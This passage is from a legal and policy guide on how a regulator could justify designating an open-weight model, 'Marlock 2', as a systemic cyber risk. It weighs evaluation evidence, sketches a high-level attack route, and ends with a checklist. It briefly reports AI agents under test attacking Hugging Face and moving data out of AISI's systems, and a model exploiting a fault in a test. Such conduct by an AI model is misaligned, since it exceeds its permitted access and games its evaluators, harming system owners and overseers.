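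Marlock's lawyers could also quote published criticism. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in real work. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. The horizons are still useful for ranking models roughly, because the same flaws affect every model's result, but they are poor evidence of what a model would do inside a real company's network.

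They are also getting old, since METR last logged an update to its list on 8 May 2026 and frontier models have kept improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report of 5 November estimating that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so a court could not check the report's figures, and a designation should not depend on them. The report is still a good reason to retest the comparison models shortly before deciding.

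Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are closer to the harm that worries the Commission. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Mythos Preview first completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A newer version completed it in six of ten attempts, and a harder range in three of ten.

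Ten attempts is a small sample, so six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The networks were small and undefended, and the testers had already given the model initial access. The results are direct evidence that a model can carry out the middle steps of an attack, but they don't show that it can get past a security team.

AISI's trend estimates are less useful than its tests, and an authority that can test a model has no reason to rely on a trend line. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two newer models then beat the faster trend, and that AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off.

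Unlike these tests, a randomised trial in biology measured whether people achieve more with a model's help. Of the novices who used mid-2025 models, 5.2% completed a set of laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of a control group. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. It is not evidence about a 2026 cyber model, but a developer could fairly cite it to show that high test scores do not automatically mean a model helps people succeed.

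Two incidents in July 2026 happened outside simulated networks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* reports that later that month, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its own research systems and traced them to AI agents it was testing. AISI sometimes gives models internet access and switches off some of their safety filters in such tests. The incidents are good evidence that some models can act against real systems, but they are more relevant to loss of human control than to crime, and Marlock 2 was not involved in either.

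The authority would have to rely on expert estimates of likelihood. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage it does. Experts estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular benchmark tasks.

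This is the right structure for the problem, but the numbers are weakly supported. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, and language models playing the role of experts estimated all nine scenarios. For the scenario that both groups estimated, the humans' increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the models'. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. In a smaller pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts raised one probability only from 25% to between 30% and 35% when they assumed that attackers had current models.

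Developers make forecasts too. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached, and they state their assumptions. They also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, although a label such as "moderate" is enough. METR (2025) has published a template for signatories' documents that includes a section on timelines.

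A company's forecast that its own model will be dangerous is strong evidence, because the company knows the model best and would gain from understating the risk. But the Code treats information about future developments as "subject to change", so a forecast is not an admission. Marlock has had no safety duties and has probably never made a forecast, and its competitors' forecasts are confidential and concern their own models. If the Commission used candid forecasts as proof against the companies that wrote them, later forecasts would also become vaguer, so it would do better to treat a forecast as a reason to test the model.

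| Evidence | Capability | Path to harm | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | General software skill, with wide margins | No | No |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Yes, directly | Middle steps of an attack | No |
| Biology trial | No | Whether test skill helps people, in another field | No |
| July 2026 incidents | Yes, for the models involved | More for loss of control than for crime | No |
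| Murray and colleagues' risk models | No | Yes | Roughly |
| Developers' forecasts under the Code | When a tier will be reached | Sometimes | Yes, if they give numbers |

### Capability

A weak draft might contain this paragraph:

> Marlock 2 has advanced cyber capabilities. Independent evaluators found that it can complete a full attack on a corporate network, and its time horizon of 14 hours is comparable to that of leading models. It has 14,000 business users in the Union. It therefore presents a systemic risk.

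The Commission has not disclosed how many attempts the model needed, which version the evaluators tested, or whether they tested the "leading models" in the same way. Without this information, the General Court could not check whether the evidence was reliable and complete, as *Tetra Laval* requires. The number of business users does not show whether the model can hack. An American judge applying *State Farm* would ask why the Secretary had not mentioned that the network was undefended.

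A stronger paragraph gives the court something to check:

> Marlock 2 matches the most advanced models in offensive cyber capability. In October 2026 our evaluators tested the version published on 1 September, after removing its safeguards by a publicly known method. They gave the three highest-scoring other models the same tools, time and instructions. On an undefended network, Marlock 2 completed the attack in 46 of 100 attempts and the others in 44, 49 and 57. On a network with staff responding to alerts, it succeeded in 9 of 100 and the others in 8 to 14. We counted seven further apparent successes as failures because the model had exploited a fault in the test. Marlock's own evaluation found 31 successes in 100, but it used a shorter time limit, which attackers would not face. Marlock 2 scores below the other models on general reasoning, but we read Article 3(64) as covering a model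 that matches the frontier in one dangerous field.

The evaluators followed the standards that the Code sets for providers, including the duty to match what relevant attackers could get out of the model. Marlock would quickly notice if the Commission's own tests fell short of those standards. It could still point to the gap between 46 and 57, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Marlock 2 is also level with the other two models, which is probably enough under *CK Telecoms*.

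The last sentence carries the most legal risk, because it raises a question of law. Marlock would argue that "high-impact capabilities" means general ability, since the Act compares general-purpose models. The Commission could cite *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for its research service, which warns that a model can score below the frontier on general tests and still help with cyberattacks. That supports the policy more than it supports the Commission's reading of the text. The Secretary does not face this problem, because the American clause does not mention the frontier.

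### The path to harm

> Criminals or hostile states could use Marlock 2 to attack critical infrastructure. Its safeguards could be removed. Such attacks could spread and cause very serious damage.

Each "could" here lacks a source, and the paragraph would fit any capable open-weight model. Under *Pfizer* it is close to pure hypothesis, and under *Sorenson* it has some logic but no evidence. The better version separates what the authority has tested from what it infers:

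> We rely on one route. First, a criminal group that already extorts companies downloads the model and removes its safeguards. Our evaluators removed them in six hours. Second, the group enters a network with a stolen password, which does not require the model. Third, the model maps the network, collects more passwords and reaches the systems that run the company's operations. Police reports in annex 3 describe groups that failed at this stage because they lacked skilled staff. Fourth, the group shuts down a supplier that serves many operators. We have not tested the fourth step and infer it from three past attacks. Marlock can block abusive accounts on its own servers, but it cannot block a group that runs the model on its own computers.

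In range tests, the testers give the model its first access to the network. This is a serious limitation if the authority claims that the model can attack a company unaided, but it matters much less if the authority has explained how criminals get in without the model.

In the EU, Marlock could object based on the text of Article 3(65), which requires a risk that can spread through the value chain. A criminal who downloads a model may seem to be outside that chain. The Commission could answer that an open model moves along its value chain when people download its published weights. It could add that the Code lists large-scale cyberattacks among the systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The Code is not law, so the Commission should include the first argument in its decision as well.

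### Likelihood

> The probability of such an attack cannot be quantified, but its consequences would be so grave that no level of risk is acceptable.

This sentence would be the worst in the file. *Pfizer* forbids an authority to demand zero risk, and the reasoning resembles OSHA's in the Benzene case. A careful estimate can be rough:

> Eleven security experts estimated each step separately. Their middle estimate is that the model would enable about ten serious attempts a year that could not otherwise happen. About one in ten of these would gain a foothold, and one in twenty of those would reach operating systems, roughly half the rate in our test on a defended network. The experts disagreed most about the last step, estimating that between 2% and 20% of the remaining attacks would cause losses of about €5 billion. The yearly chance of such a loss is therefore between 0.1% and 1%. Two experts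 considered even 0.1% too high, and annex 4 contains their reasons.

Ten attempts, multiplied by one tenth and then by one twentieth, make 0.05 attacks a year, and 2% to 20% of that is 0.1% to 1%. Marlock can challenge any of these factors, which is what a court wants to see. An authority should not borrow the numbers from a published study that advises against using them. It should also plan early, because the process can take weeks or months, and Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts to recruit nine.

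The Secretary might decide that "could pose a threat" requires no estimate, and the appeal briefs in *MetLife* support that view. But if the agency had promised an estimate in its guidance, leaving it out would repeat FSOC's mistake. The second ground is safer for an agency that has no evidence about attackers, but the agency would still have to show that the model's capabilities could threaten infrastructure.

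### Alternatives

> We considered alternatives and concluded that none would be equally effective.

Defense Secretary Hegseth made a similar finding about Anthropic, and the California judge found no discussion of alternatives behind it. The Commission should name the options, including any that Marlock proposed:

> Marlock offered to test its next version voluntarily and to delay publication of the weights if it found a serious danger. It would not agree to let us verify the tests, so we cannot treat the offer as equivalent. Network operators already have security duties, which reduce the damage from an attack but do not affect what the model can do. We also considered whether attackers would switch to another model. The three comparison models are not available for download, and their providers already have safety duties. We found two other downloadable models with related skills, which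 completed our undefended test in 11 and 14 of 100 attempts.

The comparison with other models matters most, because any claim that designation reduces risk depends on it. In the EU, the stronger closed models exceed 10^25 FLOP and are already in the class. An American agency has no automatic class, so the Secretary would have to designate the three closed models as well or explain why an open model needs duties that they do not.

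The Commission also has to explain what designation can achieve now that the weights are public. It cannot recall the copies, so the benefit has to come mainly from the March version, which it considers part of the same model. The Code's measures include holding back the weights at first and widening access in stages.

### Cost

> The cost of compliance is negligible beside the damage that a major cyberattack would cause.

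The comparison is between a cost that Marlock will certainly pay and a loss that will probably never happen. Suppose designation costs Marlock €4 million a year and removes 20% of the risk of a €5 billion loss.

| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected yearly loss | Benefit of a 20% reduction | Benefit minus cost | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €5 million | €1 million | −€3 million | 80% |
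| 0.4% | €20 million | €4 million | 0 | 20% |
| 1% | €50 million | €10 million | +€6 million | 8% |

The sign changes because the break-even point, 0.4%, lies inside the experts' range. Taking the middle of the range does not resolve this, because the result depends on how the middle is calculated. The ordinary midpoint of 0.1% and 1% is 0.55%, which gives a benefit of €5.5 million. Estimates that differ by a factor of ten are often averaged with the geometric mean instead, which gives about 0.32% and a benefit of €3.2 million. An official could pick whichever average gave the answer they wanted. The size of the loss matters just as much, since the break-even chance would be 2% for a loss of €1 billion and 0.1% for a loss of €20 billion.

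The authority then has three honest options. It can give evidence that the chance is above 0.4%. It can reduce the cost until the benefit is clearer. Or it can admit that the figures do not decide the question and explain why it prefers caution:

> Designation will cost Marlock about €4 million a year: €1.6 million for testing, €0.9 million for staff and reports, and €1.5 million from the later release of its next version. We expect designation to remove about a fifth of the risk, because copies of the current version will remain in use. On those figures, the benefits at least equal the costs if the yearly chance of the attack is 0.4% or more. Our estimates of that chance run from 0.1% to 1%, so we cannot say that the benefits exceed the costs. We have decided to act because we can lift a mistaken designation, whereas nobody can withdraw published weights. We will accept our own tests as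 Marlock's first evaluation, which saves about €1 million and lowers the break-even chance to 0.3%.

An EU court would probably accept this reasoning under *Pfizer* and *Bayer*, because the Commission compared acting with not acting and openly chose a level of protection. The Secretary has a good answer under *Michigan* because she weighed the cost. Both could still lose if the 20% reduction is a guess. If the reduction were 5%, the cost of designation would exceed its expected benefit at every probability in the experts' range, so the reduction needs as much explanation as the probability.

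Marlock would also say that €1.5 million understates the cost of the delay, because defenders use these models too. AISI staff used frontier models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of the institute's research platform, and the staff found and fixed several. The authority should say whether it has counted such benefits. If it has no figure for them, it should at least ask whether early access for security teams would preserve most of them.

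### A checklist in order of work

1. Quote the legal power and choose the ground. In the EU, decide whether the case rests on capability, reach or both. In the US, decide whether it rests on misuse or on the nature of the model.
2. Identify the model, the versions covered and every company that counts as its provider.
3. List each promise in the published guidance. Keep it, or draft the passage that explains the departure.
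4. Ask the developer for its test results, its release plans, its safeguards and the cost of each duty. Record the date of the request and any refusal.
5. Write down the path to harm before commissioning tests, so that the tests cover the least certain steps.
6. Fix the scoring rules in advance, including the treatment of cheating. Test the exact model and its rivals under the same conditions, often enough to tell them apart.
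7. Have experts estimate each step separately, and keep the dissenting estimates.
8. Compare designation with the developer's own proposals, with lighter duties, and with what attackers could do using other models.
9. Calculate the break-even chance. If it falls inside the range of estimates, choose one of the three options above and write out the reason.
10. Send the developer the draft, the test conditions and a sample of the tasks. Allow 21 days unless there is a real emergency, and answer every serious objection in the text.
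11. Repeat the comparison if a stronger model has appeared since the tests.
12. Have someone who did not work on the case check each figure against its source, and look for sentences that would read the same with another model's name in them.
13. Let the head of the authority decide only now, and announce nothing earlier.
14. Notify every company named in the decision, explain how and by when it can sue, and preserve the file exactly as it stood on the day of the decision.
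15. Set a date for retesting the model, and lift the designation if the capability behind it is no longer exceptional.
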